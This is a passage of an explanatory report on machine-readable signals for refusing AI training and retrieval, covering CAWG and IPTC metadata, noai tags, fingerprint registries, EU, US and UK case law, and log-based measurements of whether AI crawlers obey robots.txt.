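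The assertion about permitted uses comes from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). An early version of the C2PA standard included it, but C2PA (2026) clarified in January that its specification no longer has a standard assertion on data mining and that such technology is outside its scope. Outside groups can still add their own assertions. CAWG kept the old assertion's structure but changed the label prefix from `c2pa.` to `cawg.`, so software that looks only for the old labels will miss the new ones.

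The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024) defines four entries:

| Entry | Use it covers |
|---|---|
| `cawg.data_mining` | Extracting text or data from the file to find patterns, trends and correlations |
| `cawg.ai_inference` | Giving the file to a trained model as input, to infer a result |
| `cawg.ai_generative_training` | Training a model that could generate new content |
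| `cawg.ai_training` | Training other models, such as those that classify pictures or detect objects |

Each entry can be `allowed`, `notAllowed` or `constrained`. A `constrained` use needs further permission or has conditions, which the photographer can describe in a text field or with a link to a licence. A developer who finds no further information should treat `constrained` as `notAllowed`.

A photographer who accepts AI answers but refuses to help train image generators could write:

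```
"cawg.ai_inference": { "use": "allowed" },
"cawg.ai_generative_training": { "use": "notAllowed" }
```

This separates retrieval from training more clearly than TDMRep does, because grounding an answer on a picture means giving the picture to a trained model as input. But the four standard entries do not mention search, and permission for inference does not require the AI company to name the photographer or link to the source.

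The name `cawg.ai_training` is easy to misread. A photographer who sets only that entry to `notAllowed` has refused to let their work train object detectors but has expressed no preference about image generators. The entries also don't translate precisely into newer vocabularies. Keller points out that Cloudflare's Content Signals has a single category for training, so it cannot express a refusal that applies only to generative models.

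### What a signature proves

If the flood-barrier photograph passes both checks, a developer knows which credential the signer used and that the file and the assertion have not changed since they were signed. How much the credential reveals about the signer depends on who issued it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion*, a guide to its open-source software for content credentials, warns that anyone can create certain kinds of identifier and use them to claim any identity. The software therefore trusts an issuer of these identity credentials only if the person running the software has put that issuer on an approved list.

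A valid signature also does not show that the signer owns the picture. The blogger could download the photograph, add an assertion that allows every use and sign it, and that signature would be just as valid as the photographer's. Bitkom considers this problem especially serious for composite works, such as a collage of pictures by several photographers, where one signer may not hold all the rights. It also worries that creators would have to link personal identifiers to their work, which could deter people who publish under a pseudonym.

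Nor does a signature oblige an AI developer to follow the assertion.

If the blog's publishing software deletes the manifest, the copy looks like a photograph that never had one. Resizing a picture also changes its data, so it no longer matches the original hash. Software that resizes pictures has to record the change in the manifest and sign it again. Cloudflare offers customers a setting that does this when its image service transforms a picture.

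### Image metadata and noai tags

Photographers have long embedded captions, credits and copyright notices in their files. In 2023, IPTC and PLUS added a field called Data Mining, which they introduced in IPTC's *Exclude images from generative AI* (2023). The photographer picks one value from a fixed list. The main choices are:

- unspecified
- allowed
- prohibited for AI training
- prohibited for generative AI training
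- prohibited except for search engine indexing
- prohibited

The field has no separate value for grounding. A photographer who wants to appear in AI answers could choose "prohibited for generative AI training", which leaves other uses open but does not expressly allow them. According to PLUS's explanatory text, which a user copied into a script on Adobe Community's *Add support for IPTC PLUS Coalition generative AI ML training metadata* (2024), the absence of a prohibition does not mean the owner has given permission.

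The Data Mining field is easier to add than a CAWG assertion because it needs no signature. Without a signature, though, anyone with suitable software can change the field, and a recipient cannot tell who did. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, wants the EU to recognise IPTC metadata as an opt-out, arguing that news organisations and agencies have used it to carry rights information for more than 20 years.

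The art-sharing site DeviantArt introduced the `noai` and `noimageai` tags in November 2022. A site puts them in a page or an HTTP header, so they do not stay with an image file when it is copied elsewhere. `noai` asks AI developers not to train on the page's content, and `noimageai` asks them not to train on its images. The tags do not affect search listings or cover the use of content in AI answers.

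Gillham (2026), in *Noai and noimageai Tag Adoption*, found at least one of the tags on more than 88,000 domains in June 2026. Only 26.7% of those domains used the HTTP header, the form that can cover an image file or a PDF directly. Gillham, whose company sells software for detecting AI-written text, also notes that most major AI crawlers have not formally committed to honouring the tags.

### Adoption and metadata loss

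IPTC's Metawatch project scans major news sites around the world every month to measure the use of these signals and the survival of metadata. The scans vary slightly in size, so small differences between the rows below mean little.

| Signal | News publishers using it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TDMRep file | 6 of 502 | 1.2% |
| TDMRep page tag | 9 of 547 | 1.6% |
| IPTC and PLUS Data Mining field | 14 of 547 | 2.6% |
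| CAWG training and data mining assertion | 1 of 502 | 0.2% |
| noai or noimageai tag | 1 of 502 | 0.2% |

The only publisher with a CAWG assertion is IPTC itself. At eight of the 14 publishers with the Data Mining field, IPTC found it on only one or two pictures, so the field may have come with those pictures rather than from the publisher's own policy. The field can also be used to allow mining, so 14 is an upper limit on the number of refusals.

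News publishers are far more likely to use robots.txt than TDMRep. According to IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, 38.1% of them block GPTBot, and only 4% of the sites that block it also have a TDMRep file. TDMRep may be more common outside news, since the slides from W3C (2025) list major trade and academic publishers among its adopters. Bitkom puts the reported use of TDMRep at under 3%.

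Pictures on news sites rarely have embedded metadata. In its scan of November 1, 2026, IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) examined 7,350 images from 477 publishers. It found IPTC metadata in 9.9% of them and content credentials in 0.54%, or about 40 pictures. It found no IPTC metadata on any picture from 377 of the publishers.

IPTC downloads the lead picture from up to 20 recent articles per publisher. IPTC cannot tell from the published file whether someone removed the metadata or never added it. The scan covers only news sites, so it does not measure how often social networks remove metadata from uploaded pictures.

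Metadata loss appears to have worsened since 2018, when the company IMATAG found that 80% of editorial images had no embedded metadata. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) reports 89.3% for September 2026. The two studies sampled images differently, but IPTC looks at lead pictures, which are the most likely to keep an agency's credit, so its figure should have been lower if nothing had changed. The share of images with a credit or copyright notice fell only slightly, from 8% to 7.7%.

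IPTC's *CDN analysis* only partly supports the common explanation that pictures lose their metadata because many content delivery networks, which store copies on servers close to readers, compress images automatically. The analysis found IPTC metadata in 7.4% of pictures that came through Cloudflare and 4.8% of those from Fastly, another network, but in only 12.8% of pictures for which IPTC identified no delivery network.

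Publishers can keep the metadata. USA Today had credits on none of its pictures in 2019 and on 95% of the sampled lead pictures in September 2026. But over four scans in 2026, eighteen publishers went from some metadata to none, and nine went from none to some.

Rights information that survives may still have no effect. *How do data owners say no?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a large collection of web images and captions for training AI models, and estimated that about 122 million of its samples include copyright information. It also found that the software used to gather such collections does not fully respect owners' signals. A copyright notice is less specific than a refusal of training, but developers who ignore the notice may well overlook a Data Mining field in the same file.

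### Finding a copy from its content

A developer can sometimes identify a picture that has lost its metadata by computing a fingerprint from the picture itself. The main open standard for this is the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an ISO standard since 2024. An ISCC combines several codes, including one from descriptive metadata, if available, one from the content, and one from the exact data in the file.

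The code for the exact file changes if anyone resizes the picture. To make the content code for a photograph, software reduces the picture to a rough pattern of light and dark and turns the pattern into a string of bits. A smaller or recompressed copy of the flood-barrier picture therefore gets the same string or one that differs in a few places. The developer decides how many differences still count as a match. A strict limit will miss some cropped or edited copies, and a loose one will match pictures that merely look alike.

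Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, a blog post in favour of ISCC fingerprints, says that copying and reformatting a file cannot remove or change its fingerprint. It is true that nobody can strip the fingerprint from the file, but enough editing will produce a different one. Bitkom calls the ISCC's method outdated and prone to false matches, and says that nobody has clearly defined how similar two files must be to count as a match.

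Small error rates matter at the scale of AI training. If a check wrongly matched one picture in 10,000, a developer with a billion pictures would leave out 100,000 even though nobody had refused their use. Neither Bitkom nor the blog post gives a measured error rate, so their disagreement about reliability remains unresolved.

### How an opt-out registry would work

A fingerprint does not express a permission. It has to lead to a record that does, which is the purpose of an opt-out registry. In July 2026 the European Commission published a study of whether the EU should have one. The blog post describes two processes. To opt out, a photographer would:

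1. compute the picture's ISCC, possibly in a web browser without uploading the picture
2. create a record in the registry
3. add the opt-out to that record

A developer would obtain a picture, compute its ISCC and look for a match in the registry. The check could be part of the software that prepares training data. It comes after the crawl because the developer needs the file to compute the code. The study also describes a list of websites that have opted out, which developers could consult before crawling.

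Unlike a robots.txt check during the crawl, a registry check before training can catch opt-outs made after the download. If a company downloads the flood-barrier picture from the blog in February and the photographer registers an opt-out in March, a registry check before training begins in April will find her refusal, even though no signal accompanied the picture when the crawler fetched it. She could also withdraw the opt-out later by changing one record, without finding every copy. A company that checked only in February would miss both changes, and neither would alter a model already trained on the picture.

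A fingerprint registry can separate retrieval from training only if its records have separate categories for them. The Commission studied opt-outs from text and data mining, and a registry that recorded only that choice would be as broad as TDMRep. Liccium's TDM·AI protocol, which relies on ISCC fingerprints, takes its categories from an existing vocabulary, according to Keller.

A registry would also contain mistaken or false claims. The Commission's study includes procedures for disputes, but the registry would not "adjudicate ownership", according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. It would not store works or sell licences either. If the blogger and the photographer both registered the flood-barrier picture with different preferences, a developer would need a rule for which record to follow until the two settled their dispute.

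STM, the trade association for academic publishers, objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that a registry would be expensive to build and maintain but would not resolve whether AI companies comply.

### Private registries and the EU's plans

Spawning, a start-up, ran the best-known private registry, called Do Not Train, and also proposed a file for websites called ai.txt (not the version with separate terms for actions such as rephrasing). Keller writes that both ended after Spawning apparently stopped operating in summer 2025. Bitkom's complaints about the registry included outages, slow lookups and the lack of any check on who owned a registered work. Four of the 502 news publishers in IPTC's */ai.txt* still had the ai.txt file on their sites. Developers can still read embedded metadata after the organisation behind it closes, but they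 cannot use registry entries that they can no longer look up.

The British government considered a "do not train" registry as part of a copyright reform that would have allowed AI training unless rightsholders opted out. Respondents objected that individual creators could not realistically opt out across many platforms and copies. Pinsent Masons reports that the government has shelved the proposal and is gathering more evidence.

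EU officials are leaning toward connecting several registries. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the Commission's study found a registry technically feasible and proposed a pilot in which a central search tool would link to registries run by industry or national bodies. The Commission has not decided to build it. It will consider its next steps in light of the study and of work at the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), according to *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*, a notice from the Greek copyright office (OPI).

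The EUIPO opened a Copyright Knowledge Centre in November 2025. In slides the following month, Temmink (2025) said the centre's tasks included technical support for bringing together opt-out information, for example in a federated database. This would let developers search several separately run collections at once. The office has taken a similar approach with CopyrightView, a project for access to copyright information. Wolters Kluwer's *The EUIPO’s Metadata Mapping Study* describes CopyrightView as a layer over existing databases, not a new central one.

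CommonsDB, a pilot public registry, lists works in the public domain, so it records that anyone may use a work, the opposite of an opt-out. McCarthy (2026), in *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference*, reports that AI developers took part in the project's final conference, held at the EUIPO on September 14, 2026. Keller and Posth (2026), in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, draw on 18 months of building and running the registry to propose a network of certified registries with a role for public institutions. Posth works at Liccium, which could benefit from such a network. Keller and Posth also say that creators who opt out still cannot count on their refusal reaching the companies that must respect it.

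## When the law requires a signal to be followed

In the European Union, a machine-readable refusal can make it illegal to copy a work for analysis. EU copyright law generally permits text and data mining, but a rightsholder can opt a work out. The photographer of the flood barrier can therefore make her refusal legally binding, provided that it takes a form the law recognises and covers what the developer does with her picture.

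### From the copyright directive to the code of practice

Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, and to keep the copy for as long as the mining requires. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for content on the public web. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* confirms that a developer who wants to mine a reserved work needs the rightsholder's authorisation.

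Article 3 contains a separate exception for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research. Rightsholders cannot opt out of it, so a university covered by Article 3 may mine the photograph whatever signal it carries.

The AI Act also requires companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and following reservations made under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive. This duty, in Article 53(1)(c), has applied since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The photographer cannot use Article 53 to claim damages from a developer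 and would need a copyright claim of her own.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. In Measure 1.3, signatories make two promises about the crawlers they use for mining and training:

- Their crawlers will follow robots.txt as it stands, along with any later version that the IETF shows to be workable for AI companies and publishers.
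- They will follow other suitable machine-readable protocols, if a European or international standards body has adopted them or if a process run at EU level has identified them.

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which doesn't contain the copyright promises, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Office supervises companies under Article 53 whether or not they signed.

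A signatory could keep the promise about robots.txt and still disregard the shared training token, which does not name a crawler. The second promise would cover the token once a standards body adopted it or the EU process identified it. Measure 1.3 also concerns crawling for mining and training, so it gives publishers little help when an assistant fetches a page at a user's request.

The code encourages signatories that run search engines to ensure that a site can refuse mining without harming its search listing. The British competition order is stronger because it prohibits Google from penalising publishers who use its controls.

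### The list of accepted protocols

The second promise depends heavily on a list that the Commission committed to publishing. In December 2025 it opened a consultation on which opt-out protocols are technically feasible and how widely people use them. It extended the deadline from January 9 to January 23, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*. Rightsholders and AI companies would then try to reach general agreement in workshops. After that, the Commission would publish the list and review it at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*.

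CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* reports that the consultation produced an evaluation of seven protocols and drew strong disagreement. CEPIC supports IPTC metadata, for example, while Bitkom objects to TDMRep and fingerprints.

When the Commission replied to Parliament in 2026, it was still working toward an agreement, and CEPIC describes the recognised set of protocols as a goal. Until that set is published, robots.txt is the only protocol that every signatory to the copyright chapter has promised by name to follow. This favours people who control a website over those who, like the photographer, control only a work.

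However, a missing entry would not invalidate her reservation. The list will show what the Commission expects of model developers under the AI Act, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over what Article 4(3) means. A court could accept a signal that the list omits.

### When can a machine read a sentence?

German courts have gone furthest in deciding what form a reservation must take. The stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that publishes free datasets for AI training. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of the court's announcement, describes the case.

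LAION started from an American dataset of image addresses and captions. In the second half of 2021 it downloaded the pictures, used software to check whether each caption matched its picture, and discarded poor matches. It then published the addresses and captions of the remaining 5.85 billion pictures, but not the pictures themselves. One of the pictures it downloaded was a preview of a photograph by Kneschke on a stock agency's website. The site prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* reports that this ban was written in ordinary prose in both the site's terms of service and its source code.

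The courts had to decide whether LAION could rely on a mining exception despite that ban. The directive gives machine-readable reservations as an example, but under German law, a reservation for works available online counts only if it is machine-readable.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on September 27, 2024, because it found that the research exception covered LAION. It did not need to rule on the ban, but it suggested that ordinary language might well count as machine-readable now that AI systems can understand it.

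The Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal on December 10, 2025, and held that LAION could also rely on the general exception. Checking a picture against its caption is an automated analysis that yields information about whether the two match, so the court did not have to decide whether training a model is also text and data mining. The court was stricter than the lower court about the wording of the agency's ban. It held that the ban did not count as a reservation because Kneschke had not shown that software could read it in the second half of 2021.

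The law firm Garrigues explains that the appeal court linked machine-readability to automatic execution. Software must be able to find the reservation, interpret it and apply it reliably, because mining is automated. On this reading, a page that a computer can open and display as text is not necessarily machine-readable.

The date was important because the test depends on the technology available at the time. A clause that crawlers could not interpret in 2021 might be an effective reservation in 2026. But if the photographer had to prove what software could do on the day of a download, she would probably need an expert witness and records that only the developer holds. A robots.txt rule avoids most of that difficulty, because crawlers were built to apply such rules automatically.

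The research exception gave LAION a second defence. The appeal court accepted that LAION, an association with no commercial purpose, was doing applied research when it built the dataset, even though companies can use the results. A machine-readable reservation would therefore not have helped Kneschke against LAION, but it could help against a company that uses the dataset. LAION distributes links, so the company has to download the pictures again and needs its own legal basis for doing so.

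Kneschke has appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which scheduled a hearing for September 3, 2026. The German news site Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives December 17 as the date of the decision. The judges could uphold the result on the research exception alone, without deciding what makes a reservation machine-readable.

Neither Hamburg ruling settles what happens when a refusal comes after the download, because Kneschke complained only about the 2021 download. Suppose a developer copies the newspaper's article in February, the newspaper reserves its rights in March, and the developer trains a model in April. The February copy was legal, and the developer may keep it for as long as the mining requires. The newspaper could argue that training makes new copies in April and that its reservation covers them. The developer would answer that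 those copies are part of the mining it lawfully began in February.

### A refusal that names only some bots

A reservation can be machine-readable and still not cover the company that copies the work. The Amsterdam District Court dealt with this problem on October 30, 2024, in a case that DPG Media and other Dutch publishers brought against HowardsHome. HowardsHome monitors news sites and alerts its business customers to relevant articles. It relied on the text and data mining exception, and the publishers replied that they had opted out in robots.txt.

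The rules the publishers cited named particular AI bots, including CCBot and OpenAI's GPTBot, but not the crawler of HowardsHome, a Dutch monitoring service. The court held that the publishers had not validly reserved their rights against HowardsHome. A reservation has to be express, and a rule that names only OpenAI's crawler does not expressly cover another company's.

The regional newspaper's robots.txt has the same weakness. A start-up with a new training crawler could use the Amsterdam court's reasoning to argue that the newspaper had not reserved its rights in the articles against the start-up.

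A signal that specifies the use fits the legal test better. A TDMRep value of 1 applies to everyone, and the shared training token could in principle serve as a reservation against companies that never promised to support it. Such a company might argue that its software could not interpret the token, which would again raise the Hamburg court's question of what machines could read at the time. That defence should become harder to make as the largest developers start to process the token automatically.

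### The first generative AI case at the EU Court of Justice

In *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), a Hungarian court has asked the Court of Justice about training and retrieval. Like Company runs several web portals, including one with free, advertising-funded articles about Lake Balaton. It claims that Google used its articles to train the models behind Gemini, and that the chatbot reproduced them in its answers between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on the press publishers' right, which covers the online use of news publications, rather than on copyright in the articles.

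In one example, a user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to a lake. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the answer described a 25-metre pool and public criticism of the plan, neither of which was in the article.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court's judges, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. He recommended that the court not answer the two questions about training. He saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, and he did not regard training as an online use of a press publication. He still addressed the questions for completeness. CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his view that, as a rule, the mining exception permits training on protected works.

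A developer loses that protection if it obtains works unlawfully, for instance from pirate sites, or if the rightsholder has opted out. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar would accept an opt-out in robots.txt, which he names as a common method, and that he expressly includes Google-Extended. He would also accept that a clause in a site's terms may be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it. That leaves more room for ordinary language than the Hamburg appeal court found in 2021, though both tests depend on what crawlers can do.

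His acceptance of Google-Extended also suggests that a rightsholder can reserve some uses and leave others open. If the token counts as a reservation, the newspaper should be able to refuse AI training under EU law and still permit indexing.

This part of the opinion has less authority than its detail might suggest. Szpunar warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that he sometimes offers only "a provisional view" on the hypothetical questions. Opinions do not bind the judges, and if the judges follow his advice, they will not rule on training in this case. The judges have begun deliberating but have not set a date for judgment.

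**Answers that draw on retrieved articles.** Szpunar advises the court to concentrate on retrieval. He considers grounding an online use of the article, so the press publishers' right can apply. But the right protects the way an article is written and not the facts it contains. He sees a relevant reproduction in two situations:

- The chatbot reached the article unlawfully, in particular by getting around an effective technical measure such as a paywall.
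- The answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

If a chatbot's answers to relevant questions systematically include an article's wording, the chatbot also makes the article available to the public, which the publisher has a separate right to control. The company behind the chatbot is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or it has not taken credible and effective precautions.

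If an assistant reads the flood-barrier article and replies that the barrier will open in May, it has repeated a fact, which anyone may do. But an answer that retells the article nearly sentence by sentence could infringe copyright, even if the newspaper had published no signal. According to Rijo, Szpunar doubts that the dolphin summary is close enough to its source to infringe.

Google argued that a publisher who leaves its articles open to everyone implicitly agrees to this use. Szpunar disagrees, partly because Google uses the same bots for search and the chatbot, so blocking them "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines" (quoted in Schrepel, 2026, *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*). A publisher's failure to refuse is therefore weak evidence of consent.

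Schrepel thinks Szpunar draws too little from this observation. Elsewhere in the opinion, Szpunar expects publishers to have a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their news. Schrepel replies that a newspaper which blocks the bots may lose most of its readers, while the chatbot can ground its answer on another newspaper. He also notes that the opinion cites none of the competition authorities that have studied this market. His objection concerns the practical value of the right more than its scope. It is persuasive wherever one crawler serves both purposes, because a publisher cannot use refusal as leverage if refusing would lose it too many readers.

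### Does text and data mining include retrieval?

The directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information". Lawmakers wrote this definition before chatbots were common, and courts and advisers disagree about what it covers.

| What a company does with a work | Is it text and data mining? | What follows from a valid reservation |
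|---|---|---|
| Collects and checks training data | Yes, according to the Hamburg appeal court and a Munich court | The company needs a licence, unless the research exception applies |
| Trains a model | Generally yes, according to Szpunar; no, according to the Munich court | On Szpunar's view, the company needs a licence. On the Munich view, it cannot rely on the mining exception in any case |
| Scrapes and indexes pages on a large scale | Yes, according to the Budapest Court of Appeal | A reservation of all mining could extend to search |
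| Grounds an answer on an article | Szpunar judges it under the press publishers' right | The result depends mainly on how the company reached the article and how closely the answer follows it |

The Munich ruling came in 2025, in a case GEMA, a German music rights society, brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the mining exception covers copies made while assembling training data but not copies made during training, because the latter do more than prepare for mining. An appeal is pending. If the Munich view prevailed, an AI company could not rely on the exception for training even where the rightsholder had not opted out, so opting out would matter less.

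Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* argues that, if the Court of Justice endorsed the Budapest approach, Article 4 would govern almost all automated reading of the web. A publisher who sets TDMRep to 1 in order to refuse AI training might then have reserved its rights against search indexing too.

It is less clear whether the mining exception covers retrieval. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, points out that data used in retrieval is generally not part of a model's learning process. This distinguishes retrieval from training technically, but the directive's definition of mining does not require learning. A model that analyses an article to find an opening date arguably generates information from it. If a court accepted that argument, the chatbot's temporary copies could fall under the exception, and a publisher's reservation could remove them from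 it.

The legal category therefore does not match the distinction between retrieval and training. An EU publisher that wants to refuse one and allow the other should name the use in its signal, because a general reservation of text and data mining may also cover the use it wants to allow. For grounding, a paywall or an effective block on bots would give the publisher a stronger case than a robots.txt rule. The Commission is reviewing the directive and plans to examine whether the current rules deal adequately with AI answers that replace visits to news sites.

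### United States: a sign on the lawn

American copyright law has no counterpart to Article 4(3), so publishers have tried to apply older rules to signals. One is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work.

Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and PCMag, sued OpenAI in April 2025. It argued, among other things, that OpenAI's crawlers had violated section 1201 by ignoring robots.txt. Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed that claim in December 2025. Under the statute, a measure controls access only if a visitor has to apply information (such as a password), a process or a treatment to get in. Robots.txt doesn't require this, because a crawler can get the page without opening the file. Stein compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign. He also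 held that ignoring robots.txt is not circumvention.

The decision does not bind other judges, but it is consistent with the robots.txt standard. Publishers are more likely to succeed under section 1201 when a scraper gets past a real barrier. Reddit made this kind of claim in October 2025, when it sued the scraping company SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity over the technical controls that Google uses to keep scrapers out of its search results.

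A site can also try to turn its signal into a contract. Cloudflare's explanatory text for robots.txt does this by making compliance a condition of access. The site then has to show that the crawler's operator agreed, which is difficult when nobody logged in or clicked a button. In January 2024, a federal judge in California held in *Meta v. Bright Data* that Meta's terms did not prohibit a company from scraping public pages while logged out.

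A court may refuse to enforce even a valid contract if it merely recreates copyright. In May 2024 another California judge dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against the same scraping company. He reasoned that X was trying to control the copying of public posts in ways that conflicted with federal copyright law. Unlike X, a newspaper usually owns the copyright in its articles, so it can sue for infringement directly.

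The outcome of such a lawsuit usually depends on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. The owner's objection is not one of these factors. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a song parody, the Supreme Court said that a fair use needs no permission, so a refused request does not count against the copier. `train-ai=n` therefore does not make training on the flood-barrier article unlawful if the training is fair use, and a missing signal does not excuse training that is not.

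A signal may still matter indirectly. A publisher that signals that it refuses AI training on its archive, but offers to license it, could cite the offer as evidence of a market that unlicensed training harms.

American courts have also disagreed about whether a site owner who sets no restriction has given permission. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a Nevada court held that an author had implicitly licensed Google to show cached copies of his pages, because he knew that a no-archive tag would prevent this and chose not to use it. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a New York court rejected a news-monitoring company's similar argument that the absence of a robots.txt restriction amounted to a licence, partly because publishers would then have had to block every unwelcome crawler. The *Meltwater* reasoning is close to Szpunar's on implied consent, and it suits the AI market better than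 the reasoning in *Field*, since few site owners can know every developer that might use their pages.

### United Kingdom: no general exception to opt out of

British law has no broad mining exception like Article 4. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows computational analysis of works that a person can lawfully access, but only for non-commercial research. Contract terms cannot override that permission. A developer therefore generally needs a licence for commercial training in Britain, whether or not the newspaper has published a signal.

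In December 2024 the government proposed an exception closer to the EU's that would have let developers train on works unless rightsholders opted out. Signals would have become far more important, because an author who published no signal would have lost the right to refuse. Writers, musicians and publishers objected strongly. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option, and the existing law still applies.

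That law is strict, but its reach is limited. Getty Images, which sued the London company Stability AI over its image generator, dropped its main claim about training during the trial in 2025 because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected the argument that the model was an infringing copy, because the model did not store Getty's pictures. A British photographer may therefore have a clear right to refuse commercial training in Britain but no British claim over training done abroad.

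## Measurements of whether AI crawlers comply

Before suing a company or blocking its crawler for ignoring a refusal, a publisher needs evidence that the company ignored it. For robots.txt, most of that evidence comes from server logs, which record the time of each request, the page requested, the visitor's network address and the name the visitor gave.

### How to test a crawler

Suppose the regional newspaper wants to know whether OAI-SearchBot, which may currently crawl its news pages, would obey a new rule. It could run this test:

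1. For a few weeks, it records which pages OAI-SearchBot requests under the existing rules.
2. It disallows one section, such as /sport/, and notes the time.
3. It waits at least a day, because a crawler may use a stored copy of robots.txt for that long.
4. It compares requests for /sport/ before and after the change. It also checks a section whose rule stayed the same, in case the crawler has simply become less active.

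Kim and colleagues (2025) ran controlled robots.txt experiments with bots that identify themselves. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026), a study of one website's logs, reports that compliance depended on both the bot and the directive. A crawler that obeys a crawl-delay rule might therefore still fetch a disallowed page, so publishers have to test the particular rule they rely on.

Researchers can also build sites to test compliance. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024, updated 2025) used two, one that disallowed every crawler with a wildcard rule and one that disallowed AI crawlers individually.

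Several things can make a log misleading:

- Any program can call itself GPTBot, so an apparent violation may be someone else's. Investigators check whether the request came from the company's network. That is easier with OpenAI and Apple, which publish their crawlers' addresses, than with Anthropic, ByteDance and Perplexity, which did not when Liu and colleagues looked.
- A crawler may fetch a newly disallowed page because it still has yesterday's robots.txt.
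- A crawler that never reads robots.txt may stay away from a disallowed page by chance, perhaps because nothing links to it. It then looks obedient.
- A scraper that gives no name, or gives a browser's name, looks like a human visitor. Its violations do not enter the count at all.
- The rule itself may be faulty. About 1% of the sites that Liu and colleagues studied had mistakes in robots.txt, such as a path without its opening slash.

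### Training and search crawlers

Liu and colleagues logged visits to their two sites from September 2024 to March 2025. They linked to the sites from other pages but did not prompt any crawler to visit. Eight scheduled AI crawlers visited the sites.

| Type of crawler | Obeyed robots.txt | Did not obey |
|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot, Meta-ExternalAgent | Bytespider |
| Search | OAI-SearchBot, Applebot, Amazonbot | – |

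This is good evidence that the largest American companies had programmed their scheduled crawlers to follow the file. The result may not extend to other kinds of sites. Both test sites were small, with basic text and pictures, and a crawler might behave differently on a newspaper that publishes hundreds of pages a week. PerplexityBot, Cohere's crawler and You.com's crawler never visited, so the test doesn't show whether they comply.

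ByteDance's crawler, Bytespider, downloaded robots.txt and then fetched disallowed pages anyway. More recently, in the first half of 2026, it reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it in robots.txt, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*.

### Fetches that a user triggers

The results are much less consistent when an assistant fetches a page to answer a user's question. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to visit their test sites. Both assistants requested robots.txt first, found that it disallowed them, and did not fetch the pages.

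Four months later, ChatGPT-User behaved differently in a test that Cui, Zha and colleagues describe in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*. Their server's robots.txt allowed the agent everywhere except one directory. On March 28, 2025, they told ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory. In their log, ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and, within the same second, the disallowed page. An outdated copy of the file cannot explain this, because the agent had just downloaded the current one. At the time, OpenAI still promised in its documentation that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt.

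Liu and colleagues also recorded one visit from ChatGPT-User that they had not requested, during which the agent skipped robots.txt. They confirmed that the request came from OpenAI but could not explain it. With so few observations, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI changed the agent or the agent handles different kinds of request differently.

Third-party tools did far worse. ChatGPT's store offers apps by other developers, and some of them fetch web pages with their own crawlers. Liu and colleagues identified 23 such crawlers among the 5,000 most popular apps:

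| Behaviour | Crawlers (of 23) |
|---|---|
| Read robots.txt and obeyed it | 1 |
| Requested the file incorrectly because of a bug | 1 |
| Usually did not request the file | 1 |
| Never requested the file | 20 |

A newspaper's robots.txt rule disallowing ChatGPT-User therefore does not apply to most of the programs that may fetch its pages during a ChatGPT conversation. Many of those programs would not have read the file even if it had included rules for them.

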